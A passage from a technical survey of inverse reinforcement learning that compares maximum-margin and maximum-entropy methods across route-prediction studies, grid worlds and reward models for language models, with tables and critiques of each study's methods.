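Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. To decide how much variation is a lot, it simulates demonstrators who care about each feature and others who ignore it. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than random questions or further unguided demonstrations. The method works because the people had the right preferences and only needed a reminder. A reminder to think about travel time would not help the misinformed driver, who is already thinking about it.

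### Assuming only a limit on the errors

A learner can also avoid specifying the kind of error and assume only a limit on its cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from several demonstrators, each with a declared bound εₖ. A reward is feasible if, for every demonstrator k,

(best possible expected reward) − (expected reward of demonstrator k) ≤ εₖ.

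They require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, because otherwise shrinking the reward would satisfy any bound. In a finite MDP the conditions are linear, so a standard solver can handle them.

This approach gives cautious results for the misinformed driver. Suppose the weights are non-negative and add up to 2, as the true weights (1, 1) do. The driver's mistakes then lose 0.94 units per trip. With a bound of 1, the feasible weights on time run from 0.97 to 2. This range includes the true weight of 1, but the motorway is the best route only for weights below 1.33, so the learner can't tell which road to recommend. With a bound of 0.5, the range starts at 1.18 and excludes the true weight. The method therefore needs a realistic estimate of the total loss from the driver's errors, though it needs no theory of the errors themselves.

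Adding demonstrators can only shrink the feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the truly optimal policy and their bounds are small, that policy is nearly optimal under all the remaining rewards. They prove the same without any near-optimal demonstrator if each seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's bound. They also construct data sets on which the feasible set becomes nearly perfect while MaxEnt keeps a fixed error, even with a separate β for each demonstrator.

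Constant rewards always satisfy the bounds, so the method needs a rule for choosing among feasible rewards. Kim and colleagues pick the one under which the demonstrators do best compared with a policy known to be poor, such as random behaviour.

One experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the others, so the errors were systematic. The loss was how much the truly optimal policy lost under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for MaxEnt. MaxEnt gives high rewards to what demonstrators do often, and 19 out of 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

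A test with a language model gave a similar result. Each of up to five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools correctly. With feasible sets, the learned score ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% with MaxEnt. A constant score would get 50%. Both tests suit the new method because the demonstrators' skills complement each other. Twenty drivers who all wrongly expected the same roadworks would not correct one another's error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice and suggest tuning them.

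### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some errors disappear with experience. Suppose the misinformed driver makes 100 trips, hears that the roadworks have finished, and uses the correct travel time from then on. MaxEnt's weight on time is 3 after the first 100 trips, about 1.21 after 1,000 and about 1.02 after 10,000, so more data helps in this case.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer while the demonstrator is improving. The demonstrator sees the reward of each action, but the observer sees only the actions. Their weaker assumption is that the demonstrator has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn what is best by predicting that the demonstrator's latest action in each state is the right one. The total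 loss from following these predictions exceeds the demonstrator's by at most the number of states.

The observer can't learn how much better the best action is. A driver who tries every route once and then always takes the motorway has no long-run regret, whether the back streets are slightly worse or much worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any estimation method, there is a demonstrator with no long-run regret for whom the average error in the estimated rewards stays above zero.

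The observer can learn more if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, using reward estimates that converge to the truth. The observer can then infer the rewards from the frequencies of all actions so far, as MaxEnt does for the three routes. The average error shrinks to zero because the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record. This method requires a known β, and it requires a fixed total for the rewards because the frequencies determine only the differences between them. The demonstrator must also keep making random errors after learning the true rewards.

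## Which method has done better in experiments?

Besides the helicopter test described earlier, at least four studies have trained a margin method and MaxEnt on the same demonstrations. Two used real drivers, in Pittsburgh in 2008 and on Google Maps in 2023, and MaxEnt predicted their routes better both times. The other two used simulated demonstrators who never chose badly, and their results conflict.

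### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

For a 2008 study, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They matched the records to a map with over 300,000 road segments and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the remaining 7,403 trips.

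Each route had 22 features, which were the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of each kind of turn. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and destination.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| MMP | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-level model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
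| Action-level model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MMP's lack of probabilities can't explain its lower scores on the first two measures, because these require only a single predicted route, which MMP was designed to produce. Compared with predicting the fastest route, MMP matched 2.9 percentage points more of the distance and MaxEnt 6.4 points more. On the stricter measure, MaxEnt got about 475 more trips right than MMP. Ziebart and colleagues report that MaxEnt's lead over every other model was statistically significant at the 1% level.

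The two action-level rows use the same weights. In the first, the model predicts the route it gives the highest probability. In the second, an ordinary planner finds the best route under those weights, and this did slightly better. Some of the action-level model's errors therefore came from how it divides probability at each junction, not from its weights.

The study has several weaknesses. MaxEnt's developers ran all the models, although one of them, Bagnell, had also worked on MMP. They do not report which path loss or regularisation they used for MMP, and both affect the weights it learns. They also pooled all 25 drivers, who may have differed in their preferences and in how consistently they followed them.

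To save time, they trained MaxEnt on a reduced set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible routes. They do not say whether they used the same set to compute the test probabilities. If they did, MaxEnt spread its probability over fewer routes than the action-level model did, and the comparison in the last column is biased towards MaxEnt. Taken at face value, that column shows that MaxEnt gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability that the action-level model did.

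The reduced set may also have helped because it left out many routes with loops. The same algorithm did very badly on the full road map of Porto.

Ziebart and colleagues also used MaxEnt's probabilities to predict where a driver was going, which MMP can't do without further assumptions. For each possible destination, they divided the sum of exponentiated rewards for the rest of the journey by the same sum for the whole journey, then multiplied by the destination's prior probability. In one example with five possible destinations, the driver had headed west, a very inefficient way to reach any of the three eastern destinations, so nearly all the probability went to the other two.

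### Grid worlds with an optimal demonstrator

Choi and Kim tested both methods in 2011 in simulated worlds where they knew the true reward. They divided grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells into square regions and drew a reward weight for each region from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Moves failed 30% of the time and went in a random direction. They gave each learner ten trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal policy.

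The table gives averages over ten such data sets. The value lost is the demonstrator's value minus the value of the best policy under the learned reward, both measured by the true reward. The weight error is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. The "prior" columns are for a version of MaxEnt that also received the Gaussian distribution from which the true weights were drawn.

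| Number of weights | Value lost, MMP | Value lost, MaxEnt | Value lost, MaxEnt with prior | Weight error, MMP | Weight error, MaxEnt | Weight error, MaxEnt with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10.74 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 6.05 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 13.58 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 7.91 | 0.76 |
| 144 | 16.32 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.26 | 11.98 | 1.22 |
| 256 | 10.59 | 2.22 | 1.29 | 1.61 | 15.48 | 1.53 |
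| 576 | 13.72 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 2.38 | 22.11 | 2.33 |
| 1,024 | 8.87 | 2.91 | 1.88 | 3.17 | 25.52 | 3.13 |

MMP's policies were much worse than MaxEnt's, even though its weights were seven to ten times closer to the true weights. This is because the weight error depends on the length of the weight vector as well as its direction, and the length has no effect on the best policy.

Without a prior, MaxEnt keeps scaling up its weights when a demonstrator never makes a mistake, as it did for the driver who always takes the motorway. Its errors here are close to 1 per weight in the smaller problems, as one would expect if most weights had reached the ±1 limits that Choi and Kim set for the true weights.

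MMP's penalty on large weights has the opposite effect. If the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, a learner that guessed zero for every weight would have an error of about 0.1 times the square root of the number of weights, or 1.2 for 144 weights and 3.2 for 1,024. MMP's errors in those cases were 1.26 and 3.17. (Choi and Kim give 0.1 as the variance, but the errors of all the methods that used the Gaussian prior fit a standard deviation of 0.1 much better.) MMP's small errors are therefore little evidence that it found the right reward. Cosine similarity, which Zhu and colleagues used, would have been a better measure because it ignores the length of the weight vector.

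Giving MaxEnt the prior removed most of the difference in length. MaxEnt's weights were then slightly closer to the true weights than MMP's in all six cases, and its policies also improved.

Choi and Kim attribute MMP's poor policies to the small amount of data, a problem that Boularias and Chaib-draa had noted in 2010. Ten trajectories contain only 500 steps, from which the learner has to estimate up to 1,024 weights. Random slips also affect where many of those steps end. MMP compares the recorded visits with those of the best policy under its current weights. Because of the slips, there may be no reward under which the recorded visits look optimal, and the mismatch pushes the weights towards zero. MaxEnt first compares the demonstrator with someone who moves at random, so its first update already favours the regions that the demonstrator visited more often than a random mover would.

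The short trajectories may have added to the problem. Choi and Kim used a discount factor of 0.99, so the first 50 steps carry only about 40% of the total weight of an endless trajectory. If the MMP program compared 50 recorded steps with the full value of an optimal policy, even a perfect demonstrator would have seemed to perform badly.

MMP's losses may not be due to the margin objective itself. Choi and Kim also tested two versions of policy matching, which minimises the squared difference between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the learner's. The versions differed only in how they searched for the minimum, yet with 256 weights, one lost 1.28 units of value and the other lost 12.84, which is more than MMP lost. Results from a single implementation of MMP, run with little data, therefore can't show whether the objective or the search was at fault.

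### Paths without any noise

The margin method did better in *Long-Term Motion Prediction in Traffic*, a master's thesis by Hengel (2020). The thesis compares MaxEnt with LEARCH, the successor to MMP that uses regression to adjust costs. Hengel generated maps of 28 × 28 cells, where each cell's cost was a weighted sum of 16 smooth bumps. The positions of the bumps varied from map to map, but the weights stayed the same, so a learner could combine evidence from several maps. Every demonstration was the lowest-cost path between two random points.

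Hengel trained each method on 1 to 100 demonstrations per map, using up to 20 maps, and tested it on new maps. LEARCH, a margin method, needed the fewest demonstrations and MaxEnt the most. With five or more training maps, LEARCH's predicted paths improved little after about 15 demonstrations per map. With exactly five, the difference between its learned cost map and the true one approached zero as demonstrations increased, so under these conditions it recovered both the costs and the behaviour.

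These are ideal conditions for a margin method, because the demonstrator is perfect, outcomes are certain and the true cost is a weighted sum of the known features. We can't infer from this result how either method would perform on demonstrations from a driver who takes three different routes to work.

Hengel's version of MaxEnt was also at a disadvantage. As printed, its algorithm pools the demonstrations on a map, so any of their starting points can be paired with any of their destinations. When one person walks from A to B and another from C to D, the model allows the first to stop at D if D is nearer. The learner then compares the real walk to B with modelled walks to other places, which can distort the weights. More demonstrations add more possible wrong destinations. LEARCH avoids this problem because it plans a separate path for each demonstration.

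The two methods also used different update rules. LEARCH multiplied its weights by an exponential factor, which kept them positive, while MaxEnt added a multiple of the gradient. The experiment therefore varied the objective, the treatment of destinations and the update rule at once.

Hengel also tried a hybrid that replaces LEARCH's single best path with MaxEnt's expected visits, computed after adding the path loss to the map. This is close to the softmax-margin objective described earlier. The hybrid did compute expected visits separately for each demonstration. It needed fewer demonstrations than MaxEnt but more than LEARCH, and it brought no improvement in versions with neural networks.

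### Google Maps and the receding horizon

The largest comparison is by Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They wanted a reward that would let the app recommend routes like those people choose. Their map had about 200 million states, and they used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation.

To reduce the cost of MaxEnt's sum over routes, Barnes and colleagues developed receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), which uses MaxEnt's calculation for the next few choices and a best-path planner for the rest of the journey. The number of choices treated in the expensive way is the horizon, H. For each demonstrated route, the learner does the following:

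1. It finds the best possible reward from every road segment to the destination, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding lowest-cost paths.
2. It applies the soft Bellman update H times, starting from those values.
3. It turns the results into probabilities for each turn. The modelled driver makes up to H random choices with these probabilities, then follows the best path.
4. At each point on the demonstrated route, it compares journeys that begin with the demonstrated turn with journeys in which the modelled driver chooses the turn. The difference in features gives the update to the reward.

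When H is 0, there are no random choices, so the learner compares the demonstrated route with the single best one. Adding the path loss to the rewards then gives MMP's update. When H is 1, each turn depends on the best route that follows it, as in the action-level model of Bayesian IRL. When H is infinite, the method is the same as MaxEnt.

The earlier example of three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first road, shows the effect of the horizon. With H = 0, the modelled driver takes only one of the paths. With H = 1, the two that share a road each have a probability of 25%, and the separate one has 50%. With H = 2, the calculation includes the second junction, and each path has a probability of one third, as in MaxEnt.

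Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Manchester. The table shows how often the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the driver's route. An average drive contained about 100 road segments, and a single wrong segment counted as a failure.

| Reward | MMP | Action-level model | MaxEnt | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the features | 42.44% | 45.24% | 45.21% | 45.52% |
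| Neural network | 42.41% | 46.17% | 45.44% | 46.26% |
| One weight per road segment | 48.53% | 49.00% | 49.22% | 49.26% |
| Network plus one weight per segment | 46.82% | 49.88% | 50.07% | 50.30% |

MaxEnt beat MMP with every kind of reward, by 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. On a separate data set of trips by moped and scooter, its lead was 1.7 to 2.7 points. With 360,000 test routes in the nine areas, chance can't plausibly explain even the smallest of these differences. Travel times with hand-tuned penalties scored 42.74%. MMP with a linear reward did slightly worse, even though its training had started from those penalties.

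Allowing for noise seems to have mattered much more than whether the noise applied to single turns or whole routes. With a linear reward, the action-level model was 2.8 points more accurate than MMP and about as accurate as MaxEnt. Unlike in Pittsburgh, neither of the two probabilistic models was clearly better. The action-level model scored higher in five of the eight comparisons across cars and two-wheelers, and the gap was never more than 0.8 points.

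This fits the three-route example, where MMP found no preference unless one route had a majority. No method here matched more than about half of the drivers' routes, so many journeys probably had no majority route. Barnes and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The reward class can matter more than the method

The choice of reward affected accuracy more than the choice between MMP and MaxEnt. MMP with one weight per road segment reached 48.53% accuracy, well above MaxEnt with a linear reward or a neural network. Switching from a linear reward to one weight per segment raised MMP's accuracy by 6.1 points and MaxEnt's by 4.0.

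The per-segment weights worked partly by correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked one road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road, and the learner gave that segment a large positive reward. This is useful for recommending routes, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer roads with gates. A weight specific to one segment in Nottingham also can't help in a city where the learner has no demonstrations, and handling such cities was one of the main reasons for learning a reward.

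Models that predicted more routes correctly did not always give more accurate probabilities. With a linear reward, MaxEnt's average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 4.4. With one weight per segment it was 26.7, although the model predicted more routes correctly. Adding a neural network reduced it to 2.9. A user who needs to know how often drivers will take each route should therefore not choose a model by the accuracy of its top prediction.

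The evidence that RHIP is better than MaxEnt is weak. In the best configuration, RHIP led by 0.23 points for driving (p = 0.051) and led the next-best method for two-wheelers by 0.18 points (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both differences statistically significant, but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. They note that their test is conservative because all the methods were tested on the same routes. But they also tried several horizons and may have chosen the best one using the same validation routes, which would favour RHIP slightly.

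RHIP's gain in speed is clearer than its gain in accuracy. With a horizon of 10, it trained 70% faster than MaxEnt and was at least as accurate. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many alternatives for the next part of a journey and plan the rest only roughly. The small differences in accuracy are little evidence about whether this is true.

### How the Google study scaled up

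Several other changes made training on a world map possible. The ordinary MaxEnt calculation starts with a value only at the destination, and each update carries information back by one road segment. Starting from the best-path values instead made MaxEnt 16% faster without reducing accuracy. Barnes and colleagues also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel.

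They then compressed the road network in two ways. They split the few junctions with many exits into several smaller ones, so the program didn't have to reserve space for many exits at every junction. They also merged each segment that had only one possible continuation with the next segment. These changes made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on the predictions.

They rejected a much simpler approach, learning to rank a handful of candidate routes, which they attribute to the taxi study. The driver's actual route is often missing from such a short list, in which case no ranking can select it.

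MaxEnt was also unstable in training when costs were near zero, because the sum over routes can then become infinite, as in the example of the two loops. Barnes and colleagues avoided this by starting from sensible costs and choosing step sizes carefully. MMP, the action-level model and RHIP with a finite horizon don't have this problem.

The final worldwide model used RHIP and took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time to train, spread over many machines. It matched 49.58% of driving routes, compared with 42.83% for the hand-tuned penalties. Barnes and colleagues did not train MMP or MaxEnt on the whole map, so this result does not compare the three methods.

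The finished system uses only the learned rewards. When someone asks for directions, a fast planner finds the single best route, as it would with rewards learned by MMP. The system assumes drivers are noisy when it learns the rewards, but it does not add noise to its recommendations.

The drivers were using the app's navigation when Google recorded their trips, so some of them were probably following its directions. Whichever method in the study is used, a reward that fits their routes may partly reflect the app's earlier advice instead of the drivers' own preferences.

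### Robots in crowds, and other near comparisons

Robot navigation among pedestrians is another common test of IRL. Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, evaluated two IRL methods with several sets of features in large simulations. They argued that researchers usually choose features without testing the alternatives. Baghi and Dudek (2021), in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the study as evidence that learned reward weights did better than manually tuned ones, not that either algorithm did better than the other.

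Later crowd studies mostly build on MaxEnt and compare it with other kinds of methods. Baghi and Dudek's MaxEnt method, which reuses old trajectories, performed better and needed less training than an earlier deep MaxEnt method and a policy trained on a hand-written reward. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a smoothed version of deep MaxEnt with a crowd controller and a rule-based agent. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) uses MaxEnt as a baseline, along with programs that predict trajectories directly.

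These studies can show that one version of MaxEnt is better than another, but not that MaxEnt is better than a margin method. Barnes and colleagues write that MMP has lost favour because probabilistic methods are more stable and accurate. That may be a good reason to leave MMP out of new experiments, but leaving it out means the case against it rests on a few comparisons.

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) come close to a direct test in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted the action-level Boltzmann model by maximum likelihood in grid worlds and a sailing simulator, and it did better than policy matching and a game-theoretic method in every problem they studied. They also claim an advantage over the margin approach from structured prediction, but their experiments did not include a margin method.

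### Experiments still to run

None of these studies varied how noisy the demonstrator was while keeping the features, prior and optimiser the same for MMP and MaxEnt. Such an experiment could start with Hengel's perfect paths and gradually add mistakes, using a version of MaxEnt that keeps each trip's destination separate. It would show whether margin methods learn faster from good demonstrators and, if so, how many mistakes it takes to remove that advantage.

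The comparisons on real roads also used the same maps for training and testing, so they did not measure which method's reward works better after a change such as the new tunnel in the first section. Barnes and colleagues tested rewards learned in one region on other regions and found that accuracy fell, but they did not compare MMP with MaxEnt in this test.

Predicting routes doesn't establish what drivers want either, because a driver may choose a route based on a false belief about roadworks. To test the inferred preferences, researchers would need to ask drivers about them, or give drivers better information and see which routes they then choose.

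MMP's path loss lets a designer give some mistakes more weight than others, but neither study of real drivers tested this. Ratia and colleagues warn that a learner can agree with the demonstrator in most states and still do very badly by choosing wrongly in a critical one.

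## Which assumption do reward models for language models make?

Developers of language models also infer rewards from human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews this work as a form of IRL. The annotator replaces the demonstrator, and the observed behaviour is a choice between two texts instead of a trip.

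### A partition function with two terms

Most reward models use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the formula gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward gives

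P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / ( exp(r_a) + exp(r_b) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)) ).

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, so the partition function in the denominator has only two terms. If the 6–3–1 driver could choose only between the motorway and the main road, the fitted weights would give the motorway a probability of 0.296 / (0.296 + 0.148), or two thirds. The learner needs two scores per comparison and no planning or sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) both still describe this as the standard approach.

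The short sum solves the computing problem, but reward models still assume that annotators err at random, and less often as the gap in reward grows. They also assume that a single score can represent annotators' preferences. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that such a score presupposes a ranking of all the responses. If two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

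The long sum returns when the language model is tuned against the reward. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting version, π₀. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, restate the best policy when the penalty has strength κ:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/κ ) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. (Papers usually call κ "beta", but it is not the rationality coefficient.) Solving for the reward gives

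r(x, y) = κ log( π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ) + κ log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### One pair under each loss

Let d be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. Maximum likelihood gives the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The maximum margin counterpart is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d), which is MMP's loss with two options and a path loss of 1. The slopes in the table show how fast each loss falls as d grows.

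| Gap d | Logistic loss | Logistic slope | Hinge loss | Hinge slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |

The top row could be a mislabelled pair. If the reward model correctly scores one response 3 higher but the annotator chose the other, both losses push the scores towards the wrong order at nearly full strength, and only other labels can correct the error.

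Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses. If 90% prefer A, the logistic loss is lowest when A's reward leads by log 9, or 2.20. If 55% prefer A, the best lead is 0.20. The hinge loss is lowest at a lead of 1 in both cases. A minority of wrong labels therefore doesn't change the fitted lead under the hinge loss, but a near tie gets the same lead as a clear win. The logistic loss distinguishes the two, but wrong labels make the fitted preference look weaker than it is.

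If the annotators never disagree, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it did for the driver who never varies. Tang and colleagues note that the hinge loss avoids this because it stops falling once the gap reaches the margin.

The logistic loss can also include a margin m, which makes it log(1 + eᵐ⁻ᵈ). This is softmax-margin with two options. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a different margin for each pair.

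### Published comparisons

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about 80,000 pairs, using eight losses, and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared the losses on a 1-billion-parameter model, using both yes-or-no labels and graded labels such as "80% of people would prefer A".

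Liu, Zhao and colleagues instead tuned a language model directly with each loss, for summaries and for dialogue. A larger language model compared the results with reference texts, and people rated them from 1 to 5.

| Study and measure | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues, RewardBench | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues, RewardBench, yes-or-no labels | 76.7 | 75.8 |
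| Liu, Pan and colleagues, RewardBench, exact probabilities as labels | 81.9 | 78.0 |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues, summaries, win rate (%) | 71.9 | 70.8 |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues, dialogue, win rate (%) | 41.0 | 38.6 |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues, summaries, human rating | 4.02 | 3.97 |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues, dialogue, human rating | 3.37 | 3.60 |

The logistic loss does better in six of the seven rows, mostly by a small amount. Its 0.5-point lead in the first row is no larger than the effect of a small change in the data. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark and retrained the model with the logistic loss, its score rose from 93.8 to 94.3. In the dialogue task, the choice of pairs mattered far more than the choice of loss. Switching from existing human comparisons to newly sampled responses ranked by a reward model raised the logistic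 loss's win rate from 24% to 41%.

The logistic loss had its largest lead when the labels were exact probabilities. This is because, for a pair labelled as an even split, the logistic loss is lowest at a reward gap of zero, while the hinge loss is the same for any gap within the margin. The test also favoured the logistic loss because Liu, Pan and colleagues generated the probabilities by putting another model's reward gaps into the Bradley–Terry formula. They also say they tuned the hinge margin only coarsely.

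In some of their experiments, near-tied pairs were labelled as ties. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, accuracy on similar data rose by about one point, roughly as much as results varied between runs. The average logistic loss improved much more, from 1.04 to 0.33 for one model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for another, so the ties mainly corrected overconfidence. When every pair was a tie, the loss was 0.693, or log 2, the same as for a constant reward.

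Tang and colleagues tuned κ separately for several losses on a summarisation task and found that the losses reached similar peak performance. The choice of κ seemed to matter more than the choice of loss. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), a language model proposed new losses and received their test scores. A logistic loss with a small margin did better than the hinge loss but no better than the plain logistic loss.

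### Recovering the reward behind a tuned model

Researchers can also use IRL to infer the reward that a finished language model was trained on. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tested this on models with 135 to 410 million parameters, which they had tuned to avoid toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the true reward. For each model family, they built 20,000 pairs of texts, one from the original model and one from the tuned model, and treated the tuned model's text as preferred. They then fit a reward to these pairs, using the hinge loss for the maximum margin version and the logistic loss for the maximum entropy version.

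The labels record which model wrote each text, not which text someone preferred. The logistic loss can still recover the reward under ideal conditions. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted reward gap between two texts equals their gap in log(π/π₀). If tuning reached the best policy, this equals the true reward gap divided by κ, by the formula above. The hinge loss would recover only which text is more typical of the tuned model.

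Neither version was clearly better. Patel and colleagues then added a second component to the reward and trained it only on "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. For these pairs they demanded a larger margin or used a higher β. They identified failures either from the reward gaps alone or with toxicity labels as well. The table gives results for the largest model. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward classifies texts (higher is better), and the last column gives the distance from the true reward after removing differences of scale and shift (lower is better).

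| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Margin, failures from toxicity labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Entropy, failures from toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Margin, failures from gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Entropy, failures from gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier is further from the true reward than either baseline. Patel and colleagues write that the version without toxicity labels has the lowest distance, but their table contradicts this. The versions with toxicity labels did get closer to the true reward, using information the baselines didn't have.

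The recovered rewards were still useful for training. When Patel and colleagues tuned an original model again with the failure-aware reward, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for a standard IRL reward and 4% for the true reward.

They also prove that a larger margin on failures shrinks the set of rewards that fit. But if the reward is linear in features, a larger margin doesn't rule out any ranking that fits the pairs, because scaling up the weights also scales up the margins, as in MMP.

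Training harder on near ties also assumes that their labels are informative. If both texts in a pair are harmless, the label gives little information about toxicity. When few pairs contained one toxic and one harmless text, all the methods did worse, and the failure-aware ones could do worse than the baselines.

### Lowering beta for suspect judgements

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change β in the opposite direction. Where Patel and colleagues raise it for pairs that the reward fits badly, Horter and colleagues lower it for choices that look biased. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The rationality coefficient for that choice is then

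β = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−k(θ − D)) ),

and the loss is log(1 + e^(−βd)). In the main experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so β is 0.998 when D is 0.2 and 0.002 when D is 0.6. With such a steep curve, the method comes close to simply discarding suspect choices.

For example, suppose three annotators give a biased answer to a question and one gives the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the fitted reward for the correct answer is 1.1 lower than for the biased one. If the judge assigns a D of 0.6 to the biased choices and 0.2 to the correct choice, the reward for the correct answer is 5.6 higher. If the judge swaps these values, it is 7.8 lower.

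Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, with three biased labels for every correct one. After tuning with the method, the language model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before tuning and about 1.7% after tuning with a fixed β. The fixed-β result is far below the 25% share of correct labels because tuning pushes the model towards whichever answer has the higher reward, which can turn a modest majority among the labels into near certainty in the model's answers. Fixed values of β from 0.1 to 1 all gave similar results, as expected, since a shared β mainly rescales the reward.

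The labels were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles real annotators. The results also depended heavily on how well the judge detected each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for each of the 21 biases the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four it detected with under 55% accuracy. Horter and colleagues had calibrated the judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversing its scores where it was consistently wrong.

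The standard of rationality therefore comes from the judge and those examples, not from the annotators' choices. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. The method also needs some sound choices to learn from. If every annotator made the same mistake, lowering β would remove the evidence for the wrong answer but add none for the right one.

### Learning from demonstrated text

When people write good responses instead of comparing two, reward learning again uses the full trajectory likelihood. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) treats a response as a trajectory whose actions are tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. Adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, so the original MaxEnt formula applies without implying optimism about chance. But Z now sums over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about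 10⁹⁴ responses of just 20 tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning avoids this sum by training the language model to predict each next token of the demonstrated text. This copies the demonstrator without learning a separate reward. To learn a reward by maximum likelihood, the learner can compare the demonstrated texts with generated samples, as in guided cost learning. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) describes a method that draws these samples from earlier versions of the model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) trains the reward and the language model together from demonstrations alone and reports better results than supervised fine-tuning.

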